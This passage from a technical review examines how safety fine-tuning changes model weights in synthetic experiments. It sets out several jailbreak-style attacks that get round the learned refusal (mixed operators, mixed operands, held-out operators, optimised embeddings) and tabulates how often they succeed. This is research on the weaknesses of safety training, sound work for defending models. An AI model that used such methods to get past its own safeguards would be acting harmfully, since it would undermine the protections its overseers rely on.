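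The values were very high for all the safety-tuned models. In the paper's interpretation, ΔW gives the requests it processes a component that the old weights could not have computed, and this separates them from the other requests.

High values of sin θ are less remarkable than they seem, because the layer turns 192 numbers into 768. The old matrix's outputs span at most 192 dimensions, which leaves at least 576 for the left null space. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, give a formula for the overlap of two random subspaces: on average, it equals the dimension of the larger subspace divided by the total number of dimensions. For a single random direction and a 576-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space, this gives 0.75. That is the average of sin² θ, so sin θ is typically about √0.75 ≈ 0.87. An update in random directions would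 therefore also appear to lie mostly in the left null space.

The argument has to rely on comparisons. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned another model to follow instructions in the usual way, without any null tokens, and its update scored clearly lower than the safety update. They also measured the safety update after 100, 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 steps and found that its alignment with the left null space rose gradually, which supports their argument. The score expected by chance is the same at every step, so it can't explain the rise.

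Jain and colleagues repeat the measurement on the MLP's second matrix, where it could be more informative. This matrix turns the 768 numbers back into 192, so it could in principle write in every output direction and have no left null space. It has one only because the 99% rule leaves out the directions that the old weights barely used. If the rule left out 20 of the 192 directions, for instance, a random direction would score only about 0.32. Jain and colleagues report that the update projects mostly onto the left null space here too. Their plot includes the same kind of baseline, but they do not give the number of directions left out, so it is hard to say how far the result exceeds chance.

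### Two meanings of "null space"

The experiment measured the *outputs* of ΔW against the *left* null space of W_old. In the small example, the old matrix still produces (0, 1, 0) for the unsafe input, and the update adds to it. The paper's abstract instead describes safety fine-tuning as aligning unsafe inputs with the null space of the weights. Taken literally, this would mean that the old matrix turns unsafe inputs into zero, so that the layer no longer computes anything from them, which would be close to deleting the ability.

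*AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025), which builds a fine-tuning method on these results, repeats the loose version. It describes unsafe inputs as being steered into a refusal direction that is often aligned with the model's null space, and it links the update's position in the left null space to harmless inputs staying largely unchanged. But an update in the left null space doesn't necessarily leave harmless inputs unchanged. Which inputs an update affects depends on its row space, so it could write only in new directions and still do so for every input, safe or not.

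Writing at right angles to the old outputs doesn't guarantee that the old result survives. After the first matrix, the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each of the 768 numbers separately, which turns strongly negative numbers into almost zero. The new directions can spread over many of these numbers, so a large addition could push some of them far below zero and erase what the old weights contributed. Linear probes for the correct answer could test this, but the 2024 paper does not use them.

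### Which inputs trigger the update

To find out which requests ΔW acts on, Jain and colleagues took the vector a that enters the MLP at the last token of the operand, where the model is about to produce its first answer token. They scaled every vector to length 1, so that only its direction mattered, and calculated

σᵢ · (vᵢ · a)

for the 15 largest singular values of ΔW. This is how much each step of the update adds to the output. In the small example, the result is 2 for the unsafe input (0, 1) and 0 for the safe input (1, 0). An input halfway between them in direction would give about 1.4.

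The response to unsafe requests was much larger than the response to safe ones, which was close to zero. The difference came from a few leading directions and grew during fine-tuning. It was clearest for DPO and for the higher learning rate. Some neurons were closely aligned with the first of these directions, and they also responded much more strongly to unsafe requests.

This is the paper's best evidence that the update is selective. It also fits the high accuracy on safe requests, since an update that has little effect on them can't make the answers much worse.

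The measurement doesn't show how the model recognises an unsafe request. A matrix can respond only to a direction already present in its input. For the six task tokens whose safety depends on the operand, an earlier part of the network must therefore combine the task token with the operand before ΔW in a late block can respond to the result. Pretraining encouraged the model to recognise the operators and the structure of the strings, but not to sort combinations of them into safe and unsafe. Fine-tuning presumably taught it to do this, perhaps through small changes in the attention layers or earlier MLPs. The analysis concentrates on late MLPs, where the clusters were clearest, so it may describe the later steps of the mechanism better than the earlier ones.

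At each block of the network, Jain and colleagues collected the internal vectors for many requests before and after safety fine-tuning, and measured the angle between the two spaces these vectors span. The angle was larger for unsafe requests than for safe ones, and it increased with depth. So the deeper the block, the further the vectors for unsafe requests had moved from the space of vectors the original model produced.

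### Sensitivity to small changes

Safety fine-tuning also changed how much the output depends on the exact input. Jain and colleagues took the score that the model gives to its most likely first answer token, before it converts scores into probabilities, and measured how steeply this score changes with the input:

Lip(x) = ‖∇ₓ f(x)‖

Here f is the score and ∇ₓ f is the vector of its slopes with respect to the numbers that encode the input. The paper calls the result the local Lipschitzness at x. If it is 0.5, moving the input by a distance of 0.1 changes the score by at most about 0.05.

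After safety fine-tuning, this value was lower for unsafe requests and higher for safe ones. The drop was largest for DPO and unlearning. Jain and colleagues attribute the drop to the training data, in which all unsafe requests have the same answer, so the output need not depend on the details of the input. They do not give a similar reason for the rise on safe requests. The output for a safe request may now depend on more than it did before, because a different operator or operand could turn it into a refusal.

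A low slope suggests that breaking the refusal takes a larger change to the input, and the stronger methods were indeed harder to attack. But the slope only describes what happens near one input. A request with the same meaning but quite different tokens can be far from that input, where the slope gives no information.

### Scaling the update up and down

All of these measurements are correlational. They show that ΔW has certain properties in models that refuse, but the properties could be side effects of training. To test whether the update really causes the refusals, Jain and colleagues changed its size:

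W(α) = W_old + α · ΔW

Setting α to 0 gives the model before safety fine-tuning, and setting it to 1 gives the model after it. Jain and colleagues tried ten values from 0 to 1.5. If ΔW produces the refusals and affects little else, raising α should change the model's behaviour on unsafe requests and leave safe ones alone. Values above 1 should make refusal more robust than training did.

As α rose, the clusters moved further apart, and the variance among unsafe requests became more concentrated in one direction. Sensitivity continued to fall for unsafe requests and to rise for safe ones. In the SSFT models, α values above 1 also lowered the success rate of jailbreaks, with little loss of accuracy on safe requests. SSFT was the weakest of the three methods, and its update evidently had a useful direction but was too small. Raising α above 1 did not improve DPO and unlearning in the same way.

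Values of α above 1 are a better test than values between 0 and 1. Behaviour must change somewhere between 0 and 1, because the model at α = 1 is the safety-tuned model. Models with α above 1 were not produced by any training run, and nothing in the set-up guarantees that a model with 1.3 times the update will still answer safe requests correctly and resist attacks better. It does both, which is good evidence that the direction of ΔW has a causal role in refusal.

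Jain and colleagues added the ΔW from one method to models trained with another. Adding the unlearning ΔW to SSFT models made them more resistant to jailbreaks and preserved their accuracy on safe requests. The researchers also interpolated linearly from the weights of an SSFT model to those of an unlearning model. Jailbreaks gradually became less successful as the weights approached the unlearning model's, and the models kept their accuracy on safe requests. Interpolating between two trained networks often produces networks that perform badly, so the methods seem to have found closely related solutions. This is more likely because the methods all started from the same weights.

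Scaling the update shows that it matters as a whole, but not which of its properties is responsible. The paper describes the intervention as a path between the two models, which suggests that it scaled the changes in all the weights, not just in the MLPs. A sharper test would scale only the part of ΔW in the left null space, then only the rest, and compare both with a random update of the same size. Ponkshe and colleagues used similar random controls on language models, replacing the update with a random matrix or picking its directions at random.

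Researchers have since applied similar ideas in practice. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes repairing models that have lost some of their safety training by adding to their weights a refusal direction taken from the original model. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), the SafeLoRA method treats the difference between the weights of an aligned and an unaligned model as a "safety subspace", and projects later fine-tuning changes back onto it when they stray too far. Such methods assume that the difference contains something specific to safety, which Ponkshe and colleagues dispute for the Llama and Qwen models they examined.

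### How it compares with the counting wrapper

The safety update resembles, in some respects, the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found in their counting models. In both cases, the clearest changes appear in the later part of the network. A handful of neurons could carry the counting wrapper, and a few directions account for most of the safety update's effect on unsafe requests. The 2024 paper calls the change to the MLP weights minimal, which should be taken to mean that its effect depends mostly on a few directions, since none of these measurements compares the overall size of ΔW with that of the old weights.

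In both cases, the model must also have kept much of its old ability. A model that answers more than 98% of safe requests correctly has clearly kept the mappings for the eight operators that occur in them. This doesn't prove that it can still answer every unsafe request. A one-to-one mapping is essentially a table of replacements, and fine-tuning could have damaged entries that only unsafe requests use. It could also have damaged the mappings of the two operators that are unsafe with every operand, because the model never had to answer requests that used them.

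The counting wrapper depends on the old answer, so training on the shortcut encourages the model to keep its old counter. With refusal, the null token is correct whether or not the model has computed the result of the mappings, so training on unsafe requests does nothing to protect that computation. Training on safe requests protects it instead, to the extent that safe and unsafe requests use the same parts of the network.

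The formal definition from 2023 does not fit this case well because it describes the new behaviour as g(f_C(x_d)), a function of the old result alone. The choice between the null token and the old answer must also depend on whether the request is safe, which the old answer doesn't reliably show. The safety update is thus a conditional change that includes some way of recognising unsafe requests. In this respect, it is closer to the "inhibitors" that pruning revealed in some counting models, which blocked an old ability without using it.

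The 2024 paper also offers a different kind of evidence, since it reports neither pruning nor reverse fine-tuning. Setting α to 0 brings back the old behaviour only because it restores the old weights, so it can't show what the safety-tuned weights still contain. Apart from the puzzling scores on half-finished answers, the main evidence that the safety-tuned models can still answer unsafe requests comes from the inputs they fail to refuse.

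## Why do some unsafe inputs escape the learned refusal?

Fine-tuning data covers only some of the ways to request a task. In both the counting and the refusal experiments, a different form of request brought back behaviour that fine-tuning had suppressed, without any change to the weights. Such attacks are good evidence that an old ability survived, but why they work is less clear.

### One task, three names

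In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Jain and colleagues describe a counting model with three task tokens, T₁, T₂ and T₃, that all mean "count". In pretraining, T₁ appeared with every operand, so the model learned to count *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s after it. T₂ and T₃ appeared only with *a*. The team then fine-tuned the model to count *b*'s, always using T₁.

Afterwards, the model counted *a*'s poorly when prompted with T₁, but perfectly when prompted with T₂ or T₃, provided *b* had been a common operand in pretraining.

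Jain and colleagues explain this condition by a symmetry between the tokens. With a prior of 0.1% for *b*, the operand after T₁ is *a* 99.9% of the time, which makes T₁ almost interchangeable with T₂ and T₃. The model has little reason to handle the three differently, so a change in how it handles one is likely to affect the others. With a prior of 30% for *b* and 20% for *c*, the operand after T₁ is *a* only half the time. The model then has to check the operand after T₁, while after T₂ it can count *a*'s without checking.

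This fits the earlier suggestion that fine-tuned models stop using the operand token. A model that answers every T₁ request with the number of *b*'s is wrong when asked for the *a*'s, but it can still count them after T₂, where the operand never varied. The explanation for the low prior is less certain. Suppression may have spread to the other two tokens, or learning to count *b*'s from almost nothing may have damaged the *a* counter itself, as some of the probes suggested.

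Even the perfect scores don't prove that fine-tuning left counting intact. A model that treats T₁ and T₂ differently might have a separate counter for each, and fine-tuning might have destroyed only one. Jain and colleagues have some evidence against this, because linear probes could read the number of *a*'s from the middle blocks even when the request used T₁. The usual caution about probes and letter counts applies, but the model probably still counted the *a*'s for T₁ requests and then didn't report the result.

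### Four attacks on the refusing models

The 2024 paper by Jain and colleagues covers a wider range of attacks, most of them based on *Jailbroken* (2023), in which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt sort jailbreaks into two types of failure. With **competing objectives**, an input makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. With **mismatched generalisation**, the model can interpret an input that its safety training did not cover, for example because the request is in another language. There are many such inputs because safety data is usually much smaller and less varied than pretraining data.

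In the synthetic setting, each attack is a recipe for generating data:

- **Mixed operators** (competing objectives). One of the two task tokens is safe for the operand and the other is unsafe.
- **Mixed operand** (competing objectives). The grammar starts from a placeholder that can lead to both safe-dominant and unsafe-dominant ones, so that the operand combines the two. The task tokens are among the six whose safety depends on the operand.
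- **Held-out operator** (mismatched generalisation). One of the task tokens is among the two that safety fine-tuning left out. The model knows it from pretraining, and another token with the same mapping did appear in safety fine-tuning.
- **Optimised embeddings.** One to ten extra vectors follow the operand. Ten steps of gradient descent adjust them to make the correct answer more likely, within a limit on their size. This attack adapts work by Carlini and colleagues (2023) and requires access to the model's weights, since the vectors need not match any real token.

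The mixed attacks, which pair a safe operator with an unsafe one, are also cases of mismatched generalisation, so the two failure types overlap here. In every safety fine-tuning request, the two operators were either both safe or both unsafe. "Refuse if either operator is unsafe" and "refuse only if both are" therefore fit the data equally well, and the experimenters decided afterwards that the model should have learned the first rule.

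The synthetic inputs imitate competing-objectives jailbreaks imperfectly. A chatbot asked for something harmless and something harmful can do the first and decline the second. The synthetic model has to apply one mapping to the result of the other, so it can't separate the two this way.

### How often the attacks work

Jain and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 requests of each kind. The table gives the percentage of answer tokens that match the correct result of the mappings, with ordinary unsafe requests as a baseline.

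| Method | Learning rate | Ordinary unsafe request | Mixed operators | Mixed operand | Held-out operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSFT | 10⁻⁴ | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| SSFT | 10⁻⁵ | 72.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO | 10⁻⁴ | 11.8 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| DPO | 10⁻⁵ | 40.7 | 56.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| Unlearning | 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| Unlearning | 10⁻⁵ | 31.2 | 51.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |

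Jain and colleagues write that DPO and unlearning make jailbreaks and adversarial attacks harder to craft, and refer to this table. At the higher learning rate, DPO scores 31.5% on mixed operators, far below the 88.1% for supervised fine-tuning. But all six models score above 92% on the other two attacks. The DPO model gets 97.2% of the tokens right on mixed operands and 98.6% on safe requests, so it treats the two almost alike. DPO and unlearning models are less sensitive to small changes in the input, but that evidently didn't help much here. The table has no column for optimised embeddings, so it can't support the claim about those.

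DPO and unlearning models trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ resist ordinary unsafe requests and mixed operators better than those trained at 10⁻⁵, but resist the two strongest attacks slightly worse. Perhaps the higher rate tied refusal more closely to the exact requests the models had learned to refuse. The differences are only 2 to 6 points and the table gives one figure per setting, so they may be due to chance.

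### What do the scores measure?

The baseline column shows that models can score highly at both refusing and answering the same requests, which the previous section left unexplained. Each score probably measures how well the model predicts the next token given a correct start. If so, the attack scores mostly show whether the model continues an answer that someone else began.

This affects some cells more than others. An answer has 15 to 25 tokens, so the first token makes up 4% to 7% of it. A model that always refused at the first token but perfectly continued any answer it was given would score about 95%, so the 92.3% and 93.6% for held-out operators at the lower learning rate could come from models that never start answering. A model must get the first token right in well over half of the cases to score 98.5%, and in all of them to score 100%.

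Other researchers could settle this by letting the models write whole answers unaided, since Jain and colleagues have made their code public.

The table also doesn't report null tokens under attack, so we can't tell whether the unlearning model, which scores 27.1% on mixed operators, is refusing most of the time or giving wrong answers.

### What the attacks reveal about the old ability

Accuracy on safe requests didn't show whether fine-tuning had damaged the parts of the mappings that only unsafe requests use. Mixed operands help test this because they include material from unsafe-dominant placeholders, and their operators are ones that the model had learned to refuse with such material. After unlearning at 10⁻⁴, the model still gets 98.3% of tokens right on mixed operands, so its replacement tables are almost entirely intact. This holds even on the cautious reading of the score, because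 a model can't continue an answer correctly without knowing the mappings.

The two operators that are unsafe with every operand are a harder case because no safe request in fine-tuning used them. When the operand is safe-dominant, the mixed-operator attack must include one of them. The score of 88.1% for supervised fine-tuning suggests that their mappings mostly survived too. The score of 27.1% for unlearning doesn't show whether they survived, because refusal and damage to the mappings would both lower it.

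### Attacked requests resemble safe ones

Jain and colleagues repeated their internal measurements on attacked requests to find out how the attacks get through. The stronger the attack, the closer attacked requests were to safe ones inside the network. The k-means method, which had separated ordinary unsafe requests from safe ones, had trouble telling attacked requests from safe ones.

The safety update ΔW added a large term for ordinary unsafe requests but very little for attacked ones. In the two-number example from the previous section, its response was 2 for the unsafe input (0, 1) and 0 for the safe input (1, 0). An attack that moved the unsafe input to (0.95, 0.31) would reduce the response to about 0.6, which might be too weak to trigger a refusal. For mixed operands and the DPO model, the measured response was about the same as for safe requests.

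Jain and colleagues conclude that the model processes a successful attack as if it were a safe request. In their conference slides, they similarly say that ΔW does not generalise to jailbreaks. Under attack, the output's sensitivity to small changes rose towards the level for safe requests, but the two distributions did not fully merge, so the resemblance is incomplete.

Further results support this account. The term added by ΔW still shrank when the team made each attack by altering a single unsafe request, leaving most of it unchanged. In safety-tuned models, the larger the distance between the average vectors of the safe and the other requests, the less often the model followed instructions correctly. There was no such relation before safety fine-tuning, so the distance doesn't simply measure how difficult a request is.

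The third result comes from the optimised embeddings, which the team could strengthen by adding more vectors. The distance from safe requests fell gradually as the number of vectors rose from one to ten, even though gradient descent was optimising only for a correct answer, not for similarity to safe requests.

### Does the resemblance explain the escape?

The main text says that these measurements used only successful attacks, while the appendix says that they used all 1,000 requests of each kind. This discrepancy matters little for mixed operands, because nearly all of those attacks seem to succeed. But counting only successful attacks could exclude most of the mixed-operator sample against DPO.

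Selecting only successful attacks partly guarantees the result. If a model gives a varied answer instead of a row of null tokens, its internal vectors near the end of the network must be more similar to those for other varied answers, whatever the reason it failed to refuse. A fairer test would compare successful and failed attacks of the same kind and check whether the response of ΔW in an earlier block predicts which succeed. The relation between distance and accuracy provides some evidence of this sort, but it is based on averages over groups of requests, so it does little to explain why one attack succeeds and another of the same kind fails.

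The experiments that scaled ΔW up offer some causal evidence. Scaling it up protected the models with supervised fine-tuning, so ΔW must have already responded to some of the attacked requests, but too weakly. A response of zero would have stayed at zero when multiplied by 1.5, whereas the response of 0.6 in the small example would grow to 0.9. DPO and unlearning showed no similar gain, as one would expect if their response to the attacks was close to zero. This evidence is indirect, because the scaling seems to have covered the whole network and could have worked through other layers. A more direct test would add the missing term to the internal vectors of an attacked request and check whether the model then refuses.

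Even if the account is right, it doesn't explain how the earlier blocks process unsafe inputs. They apparently mark an ordinary unsafe request as unsafe before it reaches ΔW, but fail to do so for a successful attack. One could also describe this as the model inferring a different task from the input. The measurements of late MLP layers show only the effect of that failure, not its cause.

All six models correctly answer more than 93% of requests with mixed operands, even though these requests contain cues for both answering and refusing. A model that weighed the cues evenly should refuse a good share of them. The simplest explanation is that models answer by default and refuse only in response to a specific trigger, which a half-familiar operand does not set off, as we would expect if safety fine-tuning adds a conditional change to an otherwise intact ability. Mixed operators fit this explanation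 less well. DPO and unlearning models give far fewer correct answers to them, which suggests that one unsafe operator is often enough to trigger a refusal.

The model may never have learned to refuse unsafe requests that use held-out operators, because the safety data contained no requests with these tokens. It could have learned to refuse them only by treating each held-out token like the token in the safety data with the same mapping. The two tokens had to give the same results in the grammar used for safety fine-tuning, but a model can learn the same mapping separately for each token without linking them.

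The counting experiment suggests when a model might make that link. In that experiment, the other task tokens restored the count perfectly only if pretraining had given the model a reason to treat them differently from T₁. This may be because suppression spreads between tokens that a model treats alike. If so, refusal should carry over better to a held-out operator the more similarly it and its twin were used in pretraining. Experimenters can test this in the synthetic setting by varying how often the two tokens appear in the same contexts.

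## Can fine-tuning build new capabilities in other controlled tasks?

Fine-tuning built a new capability in one of the counting experiments, where a model that could hardly count *b*'s learned to count them almost perfectly. Other controlled studies, using images, arithmetic and string puzzles instead of letter counts, help show when this happens and what it takes. Several also use reinforcement learning (RL), which provides the strongest case for new abilities.

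Some later papers summarise the wrapper finding more broadly than the experiments support. *TuCo* (2025), which measures how much fine-tuning contributes to individual responses, describes wrappers as usually concentrated in a small part of the network and easy to remove with more fine-tuning. In the original experiments, this depended on the learning rate and on whether the data offered a shortcut. Luo and colleagues also found that suppressed grammar rules eventually decayed, which is another reason to qualify the summary.

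### Wrapping an answer or choosing another task

A fine-tuned model could also lose an old behaviour because it misjudges which task it faces. Suppose pretraining taught a model tasks A and B, and the model has to infer from each input x which of them applies. An ideal model would follow Bayes' rule:

P(A | x) / P(B | x) = [P(A) / P(B)] · [P(x | A) / P(x | B)]

The first factor on the right is how common A is relative to B, and the second is how much better the input fits A than B. If the tasks are equally common and an input fits A four times better, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A. After fine-tuning on B alone, the model might treat B as 20 times as common as A, even though the part of the model that performs A has not changed. The odds for the same input are then 4 to 20, so the model performs B. If an input fits A 1,000 times better, the model still performs A, at odds of 50 to 1.

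This is a more specific version of the hypothesis that fine-tuning amplifies another ability. A model with a wrapper still computes the old answer and then alters it, while a model whose task inference has changed selects a different computation instead.

The counting experiments contain evidence for both. Task tokens that fine-tuning had not used could bring back the old count, as one would expect if the model had only misjudged the task. But pretraining included no task of counting the *a*'s and adding one, so that shortcut can't be a choice among pretrained tasks. Probes could also read the number of *a*'s when the model gave a different answer. That favours a wrapper, although a model might compute both counts for every string and choose between them late.

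One could test this by running the same string through both models, copying the internal vectors from a middle block of the pretrained model into the fine-tuned model, and letting the fine-tuned model finish. If it gives the old answer, its later blocks still work as before, and the change is in an earlier choice of task. If it gives the new answer, the later blocks contain either a wrapper or a late choice. Making the input less ambiguous would help distinguish these, since clearer evidence for the old task should affect a choice but not a wrapper that acts on every input.

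In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) measured a similar kind of selection, between methods for solving a problem. They trained a language model with about 1.5 billion weights on arithmetic with 11 numbers, in which results wrap around as on a clock. Each prompt gave the numbers new labels. In "evaluation" problems the model applied a series of steps to a known number, and in "inversion" problems it found the starting number from the result. Supervised examples taught the model to work forwards, backwards or both ways on problems with two to five steps. RL then rewarded correct final answers on problems with six to nine steps. The table shows percentage accuracy on these longer problems.

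| Methods taught | Evaluation, before RL | Evaluation, after RL | Inversion, before RL | Inversion, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97.1 | 99.3 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Backwards only | 11.9 | 11.6 | 38.9 | 96.0 |
| Both, at random | 64.3 | 97.1 | 27.1 | 94.1 |

Within about 40 training steps, the model that knew both methods learned to work forwards on evaluation problems and backwards on inversion problems. The other two models had only one method each, and RL did not lead them to invent a second. RL did make the backwards-only model's existing method more reliable on inversion problems. This took longer than learning to choose between methods, and it required harder problems than those in the supervised examples.

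### Cues planted in images

Before the two central papers appeared, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, 2022) asked whether fine-tuning can stop a model from relying on a misleading cue. They used image classifiers that are not transformers. In one dataset of ten kinds of object, they added a small box to some training images, and the box's position indicated the correct label. They then fine-tuned the classifier on 2,500 images without boxes.

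To find out what the classifier relied on, the team tested it on images with no box, with the box in the correct position, and with the box in a random position. In a fourth test, they kept the box but swapped the picture for an unrelated one, so a high score means the classifier followed the box. The table gives averages over three runs, in per cent. CBFT is the team's method for changing what the model relies on.

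| Training images with a box | Fine-tuning | No box | Correct box | Random box | Random picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| 60% | Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| 60% | CBFT | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |
| 90% | Ordinary, medium learning rate | 67.2 | 95.4 | 49.6 | 46.6 |
| 90% | Ordinary, small learning rate | 64.7 | 97.9 | 15.3 | 90.7 |
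| 90% | CBFT | 67.9 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 13.1 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the classifier recognised most objects in images without a box. When an image had a box, the classifier usually went back to following it, even when the box was wrong, so the old ability could return without pruning or retraining.

This result is less surprising given that training on clean images never penalises a model for using a box. It also shows no sign of a wrapper. The fine-tuned model's box detector was not useful on images without boxes, so the result is closer to the task-inference account.

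Larger updates did change what the model relied on. Lubana and colleagues studied this by moving in a straight line from the old weights to the new ones, like scaling the safety update from α = 0 to α = 1. If the error rises along the way, a barrier separates the two models. They conjectured that models separated by a barrier must rely on different features of the input, unless the barrier exists only because their neurons are in a different order. After fine-tuning at a small or medium learning rate, they found no barrier on images with boxes, and the old and new models responded alike to altered images. After fine-tuning at a large learning rate, they found a barrier, and the new model ignored the box.

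The mechanism also changed, even at a small learning rate, when every image in the original training set had a box. That classifier could label every training image from the box alone, so it had no object recognition to reuse on clean images, and fine-tuning had to build it. A small learning rate therefore doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning only adjusts old abilities.

CBFT puts a barrier between the original weights and the new ones, and brings the average internal vectors for images with and without boxes closer together. The resulting model mostly ignored the box. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is somewhat uneven, because CBFT trains on images with and without boxes, while ordinary fine-tuning used only images without them. CBFT also worked less well on a harder dataset with 100 kinds of object. With boxes in 90% of the original images, the model trained on that dataset still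 followed the box 46.0% of the time when the picture was random. A model that ignores the box may still detect it internally, which a probe could test.

*Fine-Tuned Network Relies on Generic Representation to Solve Unseen Cognitive Task* (Lin, 2024) compared a fine-tuned GPT-2 with one trained from scratch on the same decision task, adapted from neuroscience. The fine-tuned model relied heavily on its pretrained representations, especially in later layers, while the model trained from scratch developed mechanisms more specific to the task. Pretraining had not covered this task, so a model can learn something new while reusing old representations.

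### What reinforcement learning can and cannot reinforce

In RL, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each, so it can learn only from what it already produces. Most of the studies below use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, each of which earns a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Each answer then gets the score

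A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones score about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

It is therefore hard to tell whether RL creates an ability or makes a rare success common. Researchers usually compare models by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a chance of

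1 − (1 − 1/1000)^k

of solving it within k attempts, which is about 2% for k = 16 and 64% for k = 1,024. If RL raises pass@1 but not pass@k for a large k, it has probably only made the model better at producing answers that it could already find.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion weights on known mixtures of mathematical text. The text included solutions in three recognisable formats, two of them styles of computer code and the third ordinary language. They then trained the models with RL on school-level word problems.

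A smaller model pretrained on all three formats switched almost entirely to one of them within the first pass through these problems. Accuracy on single attempts rose most during the switch, but pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of training. The model usually ended up using the format in which it was most accurate, but not always. In one run, it began with 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in the other, and RL shifted it to the second, which was more accurate. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, RL shifted the model to that format instead, and accuracy dropped.

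RL had thus strengthened one pretrained behaviour at the expense of others. But Zhao and colleagues also found that a model trained on only one format improved within that format. Because the models had already learned how to solve such problems, the experiment created little need for RL to build new capabilities.

### Learning to combine known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, set up a task that requires combining skills. They wrote 25 functions that alter a string, for example by reordering or filtering its characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. A language model with 8 billion weights first learned what each function does. It then practised on problems that gave only the functions' names. Level 1 problems apply one function, Level 2 problems apply one function to the output of another, and so on.

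RL on Level 1 problems alone raised accuracy on Level 1 to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on Level 2 and near zero on Level 3 and above. RL that included Level 2 problems raised accuracy from 5% to around 30% on Level 3 and from 1% to 15% on Level 4, although the model had not practised problems that long. The test problems also used functions that the model had not practised combining, so it can't have memorised particular pairs.

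The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. After RL on strings, a model that had already learned the basic Countdown operations solved 35% of Level 3 puzzles.

Yuan and colleagues compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, which collects the model's own correct answers and trains it to imitate them. On the same Level 2 problems, rejection fine-tuning reached 15% on Level 2 and never more than 2.6% on Level 3, while RL reached 64% and 27%. Both models started from the same weights, so the difference came from the training method.

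The model was still far from perfect at combining functions. At 90% accuracy per function and with independent errors, it should solve 0.9³, or about 73%, of the Level 3 problems. Part of the shortfall comes from applying the individual functions, which is perhaps harder when the input is another function's output. After RL, 55% of the remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function.

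Training on separate skills seems to teach models to combine them less well than training on combined tasks does. *OMEGA* (2025) found that after RL on separate mathematical skills, models did well on each but usually failed when a problem required both. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is because the training never rewarded combining the skills, which fits their own Level 1 result. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the single skills, while training on single skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

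Rewarding combined problems isn't always enough either. Krishnamurthy and colleagues chained arithmetic problems so that each answer fed into the next. Their model could solve the problems separately, but RL on chains of three to five produced no improvement unless the earlier supervised examples had included chains of two. They say this is in tension with the string results.

The results may conflict because training started at different levels of difficulty. The string model began RL with the shortest possible combinations, while the arithmetic model began with chains of at least three. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight answers contains a correct one less than 1% of the time, so RL has almost nothing to reinforce. The string model was also larger, and its pretraining data probably included plenty of code with nested functions, so RL may only have had to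 elicit an existing ability to combine them.

Models can learn to combine skills in some arrangements while remaining weak in others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked the structure of Countdown solutions during RL. Models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers and to use arrangements they had not seen in training. They mastered shallow arrangements that divide the operations evenly before deep, uneven ones, and remained weak on arrangements with most of the operations on the right-hand side.

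### When the pretraining data is known

A stronger test of whether RL creates an ability starts with a model whose whole training history is known. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million weights from scratch on artificial word problems. Each problem is a network of quantities that depend on one another, and a template turns this network into a story, such as one about animals in a zoo. A problem's difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations it requires. An answer counted as correct only if every step was also right.

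Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On these, RL improved single-attempt accuracy but never pass@128, regardless of the training problems. On longer problems, the result depended on the RL data. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the model had almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%.

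This helps to reconcile the conflicting results. RL adds little where pretraining has already taught a skill well, or where the model never succeeds and so there are no successes to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues found the largest gains between these extremes. They also found that ordinary next-token training on problems of intermediate difficulty, followed by RL, did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than RL alone with the same amount of compute.

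A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data used an unfamiliar kind of story. The unfamiliar stories in pretraining contained only the simplest problems, with two operations. RL then used both familiar and unfamiliar stories, with up to 20 operations. When the unfamiliar stories made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to transfer the model's arithmetic to them. At 1%, RL succeeded even on the longest problems.

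The models with 0% are a control for a capability that was never learned. RL could not make up for the missing experience, even though these models could do the arithmetic in other stories. Supervised fine-tuning, which taught the counting model its new letter, may be less limited because it supplies correct answers that the model would not produce on its own.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, went further and checked every step their model wrote. Their grammar has 20 letters and rules that replace a letter with a short string. During pretraining, the model applied these rules forwards and backwards at random, one at a time. In RL, it had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time would have exceeded this limit, so the model needed shortcuts.

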